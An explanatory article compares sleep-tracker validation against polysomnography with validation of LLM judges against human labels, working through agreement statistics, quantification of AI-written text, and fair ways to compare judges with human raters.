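# Why an automated measure can get totals right and categories wrong, and how AI evaluation reports should state agreement

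## What it means for an automated measure to agree with a reference

An automated measure is a device or program that assigns labels a trained person would otherwise assign by hand. To check it, researchers run it alongside a reference, a slower and more expensive method whose labels they treat as correct, and report how closely the two agree. Sleep researchers check wrist-worn trackers this way, and AI developers check programs that grade language model output.

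An automated measure can agree with a reference in several senses. A sleep tracker may get the total hours asleep nearly right but still put many of the individual half-minutes in the wrong category, just as an automated grader may get the percentage of correct answers nearly right but misjudge many of the answers. An agreement figure therefore means little until the reader knows what the researchers compared and which statistic they used.

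### A sleep tracker against polysomnography

The reference for sleep is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A trained person gives each 30-second epoch of the recording one label. If an epoch contains more than one stage, it takes the label of the stage that fills more than half of it, according to *EEG Normal Sleep* (2026) in StatPearls, a reference text for clinicians. The five labels are wake, three stages of progressively deeper sleep (N1, N2 and N3) and REM (rapid eye movement), the stage most associated with dreaming. The typical shares in the table come from StatPearls' general article on sleep stages (2026).

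| Stage | What the recording shows | Typical share of sleep | Usual tracker label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Fast brain waves, somewhat slower once the eyes close | – | Wake |
| N1 | Low, mixed-frequency waves in place of the drowsy rhythm | 5% | Light |
| N2 | Brief bursts (spindles) and long single waves (K-complexes) | 45% | Light |
| N3 | Slow, high waves | 25% | Deep |
| REM | Brain waves close to those of waking, rapid eye movements, slack muscles | 25% | REM |

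The older kind of tracker uses actigraphy, which estimates sleep and wake from movement at the wrist. In *Validity of Actigraphy Compared to Polysomnography for Sleep Assessment in Children*, Yavuz-Kodat, Reynaud and colleagues (2019) tested one such device on 26 children with autism. The device sampled movement 32 times a second, kept the highest reading from each second and added these up over each minute. At the setting that best fitted the reference, polysomnography, it labelled minutes with 80 counts or more as wake and the rest as sleep. The researchers then split each minute into two 30-second epochs so that they could match each device label to one from polysomnography. This kind of rule scores motionless wakefulness as sleep, which is one reason trackers miss wake.

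Newer trackers add an optical pulse sensor and try to tell the stages of sleep apart, usually with the four labels in the last column of the table. Miller, Sargent and Roach (2022), in *A Validation of Six Wearable Devices for Estimating Sleep*, fitted 53 healthy adults with six devices for one night in a laboratory. Four of the devices used the usual labels. The Apple Watch, read through a third-party app, combined N3 and REM as "deep", and a forehead patch called Somfit reported all five stages separately. The label "deep sleep" can therefore cover different stages on different products.

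Each participant in that study spent nine hours in bed, or 1,080 30-second epochs, which gives 1,080 pairs of labels per device. Total sleep time is the number of epochs with any label other than wake, converted to minutes. SRI's *AnalyticalPipeline v1.0.0*, a set of open-source functions for testing trackers, calculates it this way. 900 sleep labels make 450 minutes, regardless of which epochs have them.

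### An automated grader against human labels

An automated grader is a program that labels AI outputs in place of a person. It can be a test suite that runs a model's code and records a pass or a fail, or an LLM judge, which is itself a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for an LLM judge. A model answers a set of questions, the judge marks each response correct or incorrect, and the published score is the share marked correct. People and the judge both label a smaller set of responses, and the human labels serve as the reference against which the judge is compared.

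The labels can also be safe and unsafe. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, an automated judge uses a written rubric to decide whether a response commits a particular violation. Six people, working in pairs, labelled 30 responses each, so 90 responses received two human labels. The judge's label matched the human label in 86.7 percent of the resulting 180 comparisons.

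A response in an AI evaluation corresponds to an epoch in a sleep study, all of one model's responses correspond to one night, and the human rater corresponds to polysomnography. In both settings, researchers need to settle human disagreement before they can treat the reference as the truth. Miller and colleagues had a single technician score every recording, and Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or resolve their differences by a fixed rule.

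### Three levels of agreement

A measure can agree with its reference on the total over a whole set, on the total for one unit (a night or a model), or on a single case (an epoch or a response). *A standardized framework for testing the performance of sleep-tracking technology*, by Menghini, Cellini and colleagues, divides its analyses in much the same way, with one for nightly and group differences in sleep measures and another for epochs.

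A grader can match the reference's total while disagreeing with it on many individual answers. Suppose a set has 100 answers, 50 of them correct. The grader also marks 50 as correct, but 25 of those are wrong, so it must have rejected 25 correct answers. The totals match exactly, but the grader and the reference agree on only 50 of the 100 answers, about as often as if the grader had tossed a coin for each one.

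Now suppose the answers came from two models, 50 from each. Model A gave 30 correct answers, and the grader credited it with 20. Model B gave 20 correct answers, and the grader credited it with 30. The total over both models is still right, but each model's total is off by ten, and the grader ranks the worse model first.

An automated measure can be close to its reference on average and still be far off in individual cases. *Performance of wearable finger ring trackers for diagnostic sleep measurement* (Herberger, Aurnhammer et al., 2025) compared the Oura ring with polysomnography in 31 patients of a Berlin sleep laboratory. The ring recorded an average of 79.8 minutes of deep sleep, and polysomnography recorded 85.7. On single nights, the ring's estimates ranged from 211.5 minutes too low to 141.5 minutes too high. On average, it correctly labelled half of the deep-sleep epochs.

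In an AI evaluation, an automated measure can also agree with the reference at all three levels. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of how well language models know obscure facts, had three graduate annotators check an LLM judge on responses from four models. The average score was 39.2 percent by the human labels and 40.7 percent by the judge's. The gap for individual models ranged from 0.9 to 2.0 points, and both sets of labels ranked the models in the same order. On single responses, the judge and the humans agreed between 90 and 93 percent of the time. That agreement gives a reason to trust the averages, which makes the result much stronger than close averages alone.

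Agreement often improves with aggregation because scatter in the individual labels averages out. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five LLM judges against human votes on 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine AI systems. Agreement on single verdicts was low, but the judges' rankings of the systems ranged from close to the human ranking to nearly random. Two judges reversed only 2 of the 36 possible pairs, two others reversed 6, and the last reversed 15.

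Averaging does not produce good agreement for every kind of label, either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated the scores of a group of LLM judges with human ratings of the same 300 behaviour samples. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For "guardedness", the correlation was 0.60 on single samples and 0.78 on the averages for each model. For "deference", it was 0.14 on single samples, and agreement remained poor even when scores were averaged for each model.

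### The statistics, worked on the 100 answers

Most of the statistics in validation studies come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each reference category, which labels the measure gave. For the 100 answers it looks like this:

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: correct | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reference: wrong | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

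The bottom row shows the grader's totals and the right-hand column shows the reference's. The two sets of totals are identical, and they would still be identical if the four inner cells were 50, 0, 0 and 50, so only the inner cells show the quality of the labels.

| Statistic | Definition | On the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement (accuracy) | Share of all cases with the same label from both | (25 + 25) / 100 = 50% |
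| Recall of correct answers | Share of the truly correct answers that the grader marks correct | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Recall of wrong answers | Share of the truly wrong answers that the grader marks wrong | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Precision of the label "correct" | Share of the answers marked correct that truly are | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible above chance | (0.50 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0 |
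| Mean error (bias) | Average of measure minus reference, here over models A and B | (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0 answers |
| Mean absolute error | The same average with the signs ignored | (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 answers |

Several of these measures have other names. Sleep studies call recall of sleep "sensitivity" and recall of wake "specificity". Lee and colleagues use the same terms for a judge's recall of correct and of incorrect responses. Yavuz-Kodat and colleagues call precision "predicted value". Recall for wake is the share of true wake epochs that the device labelled wake, while precision is the share of epochs labelled wake that were wake. Recall and precision have the same numerator, so they must be equal for any category whose total the measure gets exactly right, as in the example.

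To calculate kappa, we also need to know how much agreement chance alone would give. The reference and the grader each label half of the answers correct. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both labels would be "correct" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the answers and "wrong" for another 25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 50 percent, the same as the grader's actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative kappa.

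Chance agreement depends on the share of cases in each category, so the same overall agreement can produce very different kappas. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had 86.7 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.71. In the study by Miller and colleagues, the Polar sports watch agreed with polysomnography on 87 percent of epochs when classifying them only as sleep or wake, but its kappa was 0.44. Calculating back from these figures gives chance agreement of about 54 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second. Chance agreement was higher for the watch because most of a night in bed is sleep, which makes a sleep label usually right even when it is assigned carelessly.

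Mean error and mean absolute error compare quantities such as minutes or scores, so researchers normally compute them over units. The two are equal in size when all the errors have the same sign. The judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* scored all four models slightly too high, and both its mean error and its mean absolute error were 1.44 points. For models A and B, the grader's errors have opposite signs and cancel, so the mean error is zero even though the grader scored both models incorrectly.

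### Correct labels imply correct totals, but not the reverse

If every label is right, every total computed from the labels is right, but a total can also be right when many labels are wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy classifier and 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 are positive. The classifier finds 830 of the positives and misses 170, and it also labels 170 of the 500 negatives as positive. Its count of positives is therefore exactly right at 1,000, while its overall agreement with the true labels is 77 percent. The paper studies methods for estimating how common a category is, and for that purpose the result is partly good news, because someone who needs only that number can do without accurate labels.

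A correct total doesn't show how accurate the individual labels are. If 50 of 100 answers are correct and a grader marks 50 as correct, its overall agreement with the reference could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Agreement would be 0 percent if the grader marked exactly the 50 wrong answers as correct.

A lopsided mix of correct and wrong answers narrows the range of possible agreement, though in a way that can mislead. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are correct and the grader marks 90 as correct. At least 80 of the correct answers must be among those 90, so overall agreement cannot fall below 80 percent. But the ten answers the grader rejected could all be correct. The grader would then have a perfect total and 80 percent agreement, but it would have found none of the ten wrong answers, and its kappa would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

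## Decide what the measure must support: a total, a ranking, a category or a single case

Whether a measure is accurate enough depends on the claim people will base on it, so it makes sense to settle the claim before choosing the checks. For example, a grader that rejects the right number of answers, but not the ones that are incorrect, is good enough for someone who only wants the model's score, but no use to someone who wants to read the model's incorrect answers and find out why it failed.

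Most claims fall into four kinds. A total is a count or share over a whole set, such as the minutes slept in a night or the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. A ranking orders models, devices or groups by their totals. A category breakdown divides a set into types, such as stages of sleep or kinds of failure. A verdict on a single case gives one epoch of sleep or one model response a label, which someone then acts on.

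For a total, the mean error has to be small, and errors on individual cases matter only if they don't cancel out. A ranking can be correct despite large errors if they are about the same for everything ranked. Suppose model A truly scores five points above model B. A judge that marks both models 20 points too low still ranks A first, but a judge that is exact on A and six points too high on B ranks B first. A category breakdown requires good recall and precision in every category, because cases missed in one category are counted in another. A verdict on a single case requires high precision for that verdict.

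### What doctors use actigraphy for

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine has judged actigraphy separately for each use. Smith, McCrae and colleagues (2018) reviewed 81 studies for the academy in *Use of Actigraphy for the Evaluation of Sleep Disorders*, which covers clinical devices and leaves out consumer trackers. A task force of clinicians decided in advance how precisely the studies had to pin down the average difference between actigraphy and polysomnography. They expressed this as the maximum width of a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of average differences compatible with the data. These are their results for adults with insomnia:

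| Quantity | Size of average difference | 95% interval | Width | Widest allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 10.1 min | −8.1 to +27.1 | 35.1 | 40 | Pass |
| Sleep latency (time taken to fall asleep) | 6.2 min | −9.1 to −2.3 | 6.8 | 30 | Pass |
| Wake after sleep onset | 1.5 min | −13.7 to +19.5 | 33.2 | 30 | Fail |
| Sleep efficiency (share of time in bed spent asleep) | 1 point | −4.9 to +3.0 | 7.8 | 5 | Fail |

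Wake after sleep onset failed even though the average difference was only 1.5 minutes, because the plausible values ranged from 13.7 minutes too low to 19.5 minutes too high.

For these four quantities, the task force limited the width of the interval but not the average difference. An actigraph that overestimated sleep by an average of between 60 and 90 minutes would pass, since that interval is only 30 minutes wide. A doctor could subtract such a consistent error, but the raw total would be badly wrong. The interval also describes an average over patients, so it can't show how far off the device may be for any one patient.

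Actigraphy did worse on measurements taken after treatment. Across seven studies, the average difference in total sleep time was 4.6 minutes, but the interval was 83.4 minutes wide, about twice the limit. Only sleep latency stayed within its limit. A clinic can therefore use actigraphy to estimate how long people with insomnia sleep, but the case for using it to decide whether a treatment lengthened their sleep is much weaker.

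Alongside the review, the task force published a clinical guideline (Smith, McCrae, Cheung and colleagues, 2018). Seven of its eight recommendations cautiously favour actigraphy, mostly for estimating how long or at what times patients sleep. For example, clinicians can use it to check, over one or two weeks, that a patient has slept enough before a daytime test for excessive sleepiness. None of the recommendations concerns sleep stages, and the task force did not consider actigraphy a substitute for polysomnography in patients who need a laboratory test.

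A rough total can be useful, as it is in home testing for sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Doctors grade its severity by the number of these events per hour of sleep. Many home tests can't tell sleep from wake, so they divide by the hours of recording, which makes the apnea look milder. Suppose a patient has 120 events in an eight-hour recording but sleeps for only six hours. The true rate is 20 an hour, but the home test gives 15. If an actigraph puts sleep at 6.5 hours, the rate is about 18.5, regardless of which half-minutes it mislabelled.

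Actigraphy exceeded the task force's limit for total sleep time in these patients too. Smith and colleagues still suggested using it when no better measure of sleep time was available. They did so because low-quality evidence indicated that it slightly improved the diagnosis compared with dividing by recording time, which assumes that the patient slept all night.

### Estimating a share without labelling the cases

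Some researchers estimate totals without relying on individual labels. Hopkins and King (2010) point out in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that social scientists who collect thousands of blog posts or speeches usually want to know what proportion belongs in a category, and have little interest in any particular document. Classifying every document and counting the labels can give badly wrong proportions, even when the classifier gets most documents right.

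Suppose 50 of 1,000 peer reviews are AI-written and a detector labels 90 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 45 of the AI-written reviews and 95 of the 950 human-written ones. The detector labels 900 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, but counting its flags gives an AI-written share of 14 percent when the true share is 5 percent.

According to *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates*, counting labels in this way gives a biased share except under a few restrictive conditions. The computer scientist George Forman proposed correcting the count for the classifier's error rates. Researchers now call the estimation of shares "quantification". According to *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), classification assumes that new cases resemble the training cases, while quantification assumes that the share of each category has changed.

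A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate of each category's share. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), following up on Hopkins and King, warn that bias in the estimated shares can grow even as the percentage of correctly classified documents rises. *A comparative evaluation of quantification methods* also found that tuning the underlying classifier had only a limited effect on the estimated shares in most cases.

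*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences came from language models, without deciding the origin of any single review. The estimate relied on language models using certain words, such as "commendable", more often than people do.

An invented example with one word shows why this works. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of AI sentences. In a collection of 100,000 sentences of unknown origin, it appears in 2.8 percent, which is 1.8 points above the human rate. If every sentence came from AI, the excess would be 9 points, so the AI share is 1.8 / 9 = 20 percent.

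The same word is nearly useless for classifying single sentences. Of the 20,000 AI sentences, 18,000 don't contain it, and people wrote 800 of the 2,800 sentences that contain it. The estimated share of AI sentences is still accurate because chance variation averages out over a large collection. The standard error, a measure of that variation, is about 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 sentences, but would be about 18 points with 100.

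Liang and colleagues used all adjectives together, except technical terms. They took the word rates for human text from reviews written before ChatGPT, and the rates for AI text from reviews they had a language model write. From these rates they calculated the probability of each sentence x if a person wrote it, P(x), and if AI wrote it, Q(x). Their estimate of the AI share is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the α that maximizes the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences.

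Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. The best of three methods that classified individual texts was off by 6.2 points on reviews from the conference that supplied the training data, and by 11.2 points on reviews from elsewhere. For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text, depending on the conference. These figures do not justify accusing any particular reviewer.

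Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the approach on a much larger scale, analysing 1,121,912 papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. By September 2024, 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts showed signs of modification by a language model, according to *The Silent Revolution*, a United Nations University summary.

A larger collection doesn't help if the reference rates are wrong. Suppose people have picked up the word "commendable" and now use it in 2 percent of their sentences. The same 2.8 percent would correspond to an AI share of 10 percent, but a method that still assumed the old rate would report 20 percent. Jerzak and colleagues note more generally that direct estimates of shares can go wrong when the meaning of language changes between the reference texts and the new ones.

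### Why a good total can give a bad ranking

An error in the reference rates does more damage when it differs between groups. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the method of Liang and colleagues to journal publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the true AI share was essentially zero everywhere. The paper first used one set of word rates for all countries and fields. The estimates averaged 4.4 percent, but were about 9 percent for the United States and at most 1 percent for Russia. Among fields, they ranged from below 1 percent in mathematics to 17 percent in economics and management.

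An error of about four points may be tolerable in a worldwide total, and it would be easy to subtract. But subtracting four points from every country would leave the United States at least eight points above Russia, even with no AI use in either country. Wu and Yao then calculated separate word rates for each combination of country and field. The average estimate hardly changed, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6, so the separate rates improved the ranking much more than the total.

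Studies of LLM judges often report a correlation with human scores, which can't detect a constant error. In this invented example, a judge scores each of four answers 0.3 lower than a person does:

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score | Human score minus human average | Judge's score minus judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
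| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The formula for correlation uses only the last two columns. Multiplying them row by row and adding the products gives 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. The sum of squares is also 0.20 in each column, so the correlation is 0.20 / √(0.20 × 0.20) = 1. Subtracting the averages removes the constant error. But the judge's score doesn't match the person's on any answer, and kappa is 0 if each score counts as a category. With a pass mark of 0.6, the person would pass three answers and the judge only one.

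Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) therefore used correlation as only the first of two tests in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 LLM judges score 1,994 answers against known correct answers. Three trained annotators scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first test, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed.

For the second test, they calculated kappa between each judge and each annotator, then compared each judge's average with the average kappa between annotators, which was 0.801. A judge reached the top tier if its average was less than one standard deviation below the annotators' average. Of the 36 judges, 27 did so, including four whose averages were more than one standard deviation above it.

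Han and colleagues illustrate the need for the second test with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 real judges came close to this pattern. The 27 judges in the top tier are also the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without using kappa. The arithmetic argument against relying on correlation still holds, but these results add little support for it.

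The boundary of the top tier is also rather uncertain, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. One judge with a kappa of 0.753 was in the top tier, while another with 0.754 was not.

Neither test shows whether a judge can rank models. A judge that is equally harsh on every model may rank them correctly despite a low kappa. A judge may also favour one model and still have a high kappa when the answers from all the models are pooled. The answers in *Judge's Verdict* came from four models, three of which were also top-tier judges. Before using one of those judges to rank the four models, a developer would need to know its mean error on each model.

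### Categories and single cases

A category breakdown is a set of totals, so methods for estimating shares can in principle supply one, although *A comparative evaluation of quantification methods* found that they perform worse with several categories than with two. But people usually also read the responses in a category or look for the prompts that produced them, which requires the category to contain the right cases. Suppose a judge sorts 100 failures into 40 refusals and 60 factual errors, and both totals are correct. If only 20 of the 40 supposed refusals are real, precision and recall for refusals are both 50 percent. A developer who studies those 40 responses to understand refusals will spend half the time on factual errors and miss the other 20 refusals.

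Actigraphy has a similar limitation with sleep stages. In *A systematic review of the performance of actigraphy in measuring sleep stages*, Yuan, Hill and colleagues (2024) found eight studies that compared wrist actigraphy with polysomnography for sleep staging. Only three reported separate results for wake and all four stages of sleep. The best average accuracy was 42.5 percent, ranging from 24.6 percent for N1 to 54.7 percent for N3. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the use of actigraphy for sleep staging. Doctors can therefore accept an actigraph's total sleep time without having good reason to trust a breakdown into stages from the same recording.

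In single cases, one verdict can be right much more often than another. The detector that was right about 90 percent of peer reviews flagged 140 of them as AI-written. Only 45 of those were, so the precision of that verdict was 32 percent. If an editor acted on every flag, about two out of three accusations would be wrong. Of the 860 reviews the detector didn't flag, 855 were human-written, so its "human-written" verdict was right more than 99 percent of the time. Precision also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the reviews had been AI-written, 90 percent of the flags would have been correct.

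Smith and colleagues advise doctors not to use actigraphy in place of electrical recordings of muscle activity to diagnose periodic limb movement disorder, in which the limbs move repeatedly during sleep. This is the sleep guideline's only recommendation against actigraphy, and the only one the task force labelled "strong". In the studies they reviewed, the two methods gave significantly different numbers of movements per hour. An overcount could lead to unnecessary treatment and an undercount to a missed diagnosis, so doctors need good recall as well as precision for this diagnosis.

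The evidence on limb movements has improved since then. *A gradual and sustainable approach to diagnosing sleep and circadian disturbances*, a 2026 review of sleep problems in dementia, cites growing evidence that ankle-worn devices can identify these movements accurately. It also says that actigraphy alone is not enough to diagnose sleep apnea, although the total sleep time it supplies can improve a home test for apnea.

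### Matching claims in AI evaluation reports to evidence

The same requirements apply to claims that AI developers and evaluators commonly make:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The model answered 72 percent of the questions correctly." | Total | A small mean error for the grader on this model's answers |
| "The new version scores three points higher than the old one." | Ranking | The grader's mean error on each version, with a difference well under three points |
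| "Model A came first out of nine." | Ranking | The grader's mean error on each model, with differences smaller than the gaps between A and the others |
| "Most failures were factual errors, and few were refusals." | Category breakdown | Recall and precision for each kind of failure |
| "The model gave no unsafe responses." | Total for one category | High recall of unsafe responses, measured on a set that contains plenty of them |
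| "This response breaks the policy." | Single case | High precision for the label "violation", at the share of violations that occurs in actual use |
| "The judge can replace a human rater." | Many single cases | Kappa between the judge and people, compared with kappa among people on the same responses, and recall and precision for each label |

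## Collect reference labels and find out how far humans agree

All the evidence in that table comes from comparing a measure with reference labels, so mistakes in the labels limit what the comparison can show. Suppose a grader is always right, and the person who supplies the reference labels is right 90 percent of the time. The two agree on 90 percent of responses, so the grader's reported accuracy would be 90 percent. A second grader that made the same mistakes as the person would score 100 percent.

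A single set of labels can't reveal this problem, so evaluators need at least two people to label some of the same cases independently. They can then measure how far people agree with each other before measuring how far a machine agrees with people.

### How far sleep scorers agree

Even trained scorers often read the same recording differently. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* gives an example of one epoch that 12 experts scored. Seven called it N2, four called it N1 and one called it wake.

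In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) had ten scorers from seven sleep centres score the same 50 nights. They compared each scorer with the majority label, the one most of the ten chose for an epoch. All ten agreed on 48 percent of epochs. In *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 11 earlier studies. Their figures are in the last column of the table, and the other figures come from the ten scorers.

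| Stage | Kappa | Agreement with the majority label | Average difference from the majority's total minutes | Kappa in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 0.76 | 86% | 13% | 0.70 |
| N1 | 0.41 | 66% | 30% | 0.24 |
| N2 | 0.67 | 86% | 9% | 0.57 |
| N3 | 0.74 | 89% | 18% | 0.57 |
| REM | 0.86 | 92% | 5% | 0.69 |
| All stages | 0.71 | 86% | – | 0.76 |

The meta-analysis has a higher kappa for all stages together than for any one stage. That couldn't happen within a single set of scorings, where the overall kappa is a weighted average of the stage kappas. *Polysomnography in Transition* reports that seven of the studies supplied the overall figure and the other four supplied the stage figures. The N1 kappa of 0.24 therefore rests on few studies, but N1 is also the hardest stage in larger ones. In *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013), more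 than 2,500 scorers matched the majority label 83 percent of the time overall and 63 percent on N1.

N1 is hard to score partly because it is short, so much of it falls in epochs that begin in one stage and end in another. It also begins when the drowsy brain rhythm fades, but about 10 percent of people don't show that rhythm when they close their eyes. Local habits also affect agreement. In the study by Nikkonen and colleagues, the three pairs of scorers who worked at the same centre had the highest kappas, from 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest kappa for any pair was 0.58.

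Raters can agree closely on N1. The three in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached a kappa of 0.87 on it. But raters can also agree closely because they share the same habits. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes a panel of 12 scorers in which the two who agreed best with each other had a kappa of 0.78. One of them had a kappa of only 0.64 with the panel's consensus, the second lowest of the 12.

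Human scorers, like trackers, agree better on totals than on categories. The ten scorers' totals for sleep differed from the majority's by an average of 391 minutes over the 50 nights, or about eight minutes a night. Any minute not scored as sleep is scored as wake, so the same 391 minutes are 1.8 percent of all sleep but 13 percent of all wake. One scorer counted 987 minutes of N1 and another counted 3,023. Polysomnography is therefore a reliable reference for total sleep time but a weak one for N1. Trackers avoid part of this problem by combining N1 and N2 as "light" sleep, on which the scorers' kappa was 0.70.

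The choice of scorers can change a measure's apparent strengths. Bakker and colleagues ran the same scoring software on three sets of recordings, each scored by a different panel. For deep sleep (N3), the software's recall was 92 percent against the first panel, 83 percent against the second and 66 percent against the third, while its precision rose from 60 to 81 to 92 percent. The patients differed as well, but Bakker and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the scorers. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that the software found too much deep sleep, although it found less than the third panel did.

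The agreement figure also needs to cover the labels a study uses. Panesar, Vichare and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison and Validation of Actigraphy Algorithms Using a Large Community Dataset*, tested actigraphy on 1,440 people. They cite scorer agreement for N1, N2, deep sleep and REM, but their own comparison needed only sleep and wake.

### When the reference is an opinion

Polysomnography records information that a wrist tracker lacks, such as brain waves. If a person is lying still with the brain waves of someone awake and the tracker records sleep, the tracker is wrong. Scorers may disagree about borderline epochs, but nobody would use the tracker to decide who is right.

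An LLM judge and a human rater usually read the same response, and the rater has no extra instrument for measuring its quality. When they disagree, either may be wrong. On a matter of taste, such as whether a summary is concise enough, perhaps neither is wrong.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the judge or the benchmark's label was wrong when the two disagreed. They compared JEV, a cheap judge that returns only the probability of each label, with the much more expensive GPT-6. One team member then re-examined the cases in which either judge had contradicted the benchmark's label, without seeing the label or the judges' verdicts.

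On the HaluEval benchmark, the judges decided whether evidence supported an answer. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of the re-examined answers, and in 24 of these the evidence didn't support the label. Correcting the labels in the sample of 240 answers cut JEV's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5 to 95.8 percent and GPT-6's from 86.7 to 98.3 percent, which put GPT-6 ahead.

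The result was different on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, logic, maths and coding. The two judges disagreed on 69 pairs of answers, and the human reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one and neither on 11. Most of the disagreements with the labels here were JEV's own errors.

Apart from 20 control cases, the reviewer checked only labels that at least one judge had disagreed with. The reviewer would have missed a wrong label that both judges agreed with, so the corrected accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

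Many evaluators, like Han and colleagues in *Judge's Verdict*, compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the two kappas were within 0.05 of each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to pressure, two people had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the judge had kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 with them. The paper concludes that ambiguous labels cause most of the disagreement. That may be right, but the people and the judge had only 30 labeled items in common. If the two labels were about equally common, the 95 percent interval for the two people's kappa would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.72.

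Even when the kappa between a judge and a person is close to the kappa between two people, the judge may make errors that a person wouldn't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when users disagree with them. For the label describing what happened to the model's original claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. But on responses where both people chose the same label, the judge chose it only 45 percent of the time. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for those errors, since the two people agreed. The judge did much better, at 85 percent, when it only had to label whether the model kept or dropped the claim.

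### A fair comparison between judges and people

Many studies combine several people's ratings into one reference label, usually the median or the majority. They then compare how well the judge agrees with this pooled label to how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling removes some of the individual raters' errors.

Suppose five people label each response good or bad, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of responses. The majority of the five is right 94.2 percent of the time. An automated judge with the same accuracy as each person, also making independent errors, agrees with that majority on 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 77 percent. The judge looks nine points better than the people, though it is no more accurate than any of them. The fair comparison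 is with a sixth person of the same accuracy, who would also agree with the majority on 77 percent of responses.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this reasoning to three software engineering benchmarks, using the judge that had done best in each original study:

- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three ratings each for content, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
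- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why, and the judge was GPT-4.
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

For the fair baseline, they compared each rater with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but penalizes small disagreements on a rating scale less than large ones.

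| Ratings | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Person with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
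| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

People lead the judges on all nine sets of ratings under the fair comparison, and also when the judge counts as one more rater, without any pooling. The lead is small for the reasons in commit messages, and for readability it could be due to chance. On these two sets, the judges appear to beat people under the usual comparison.

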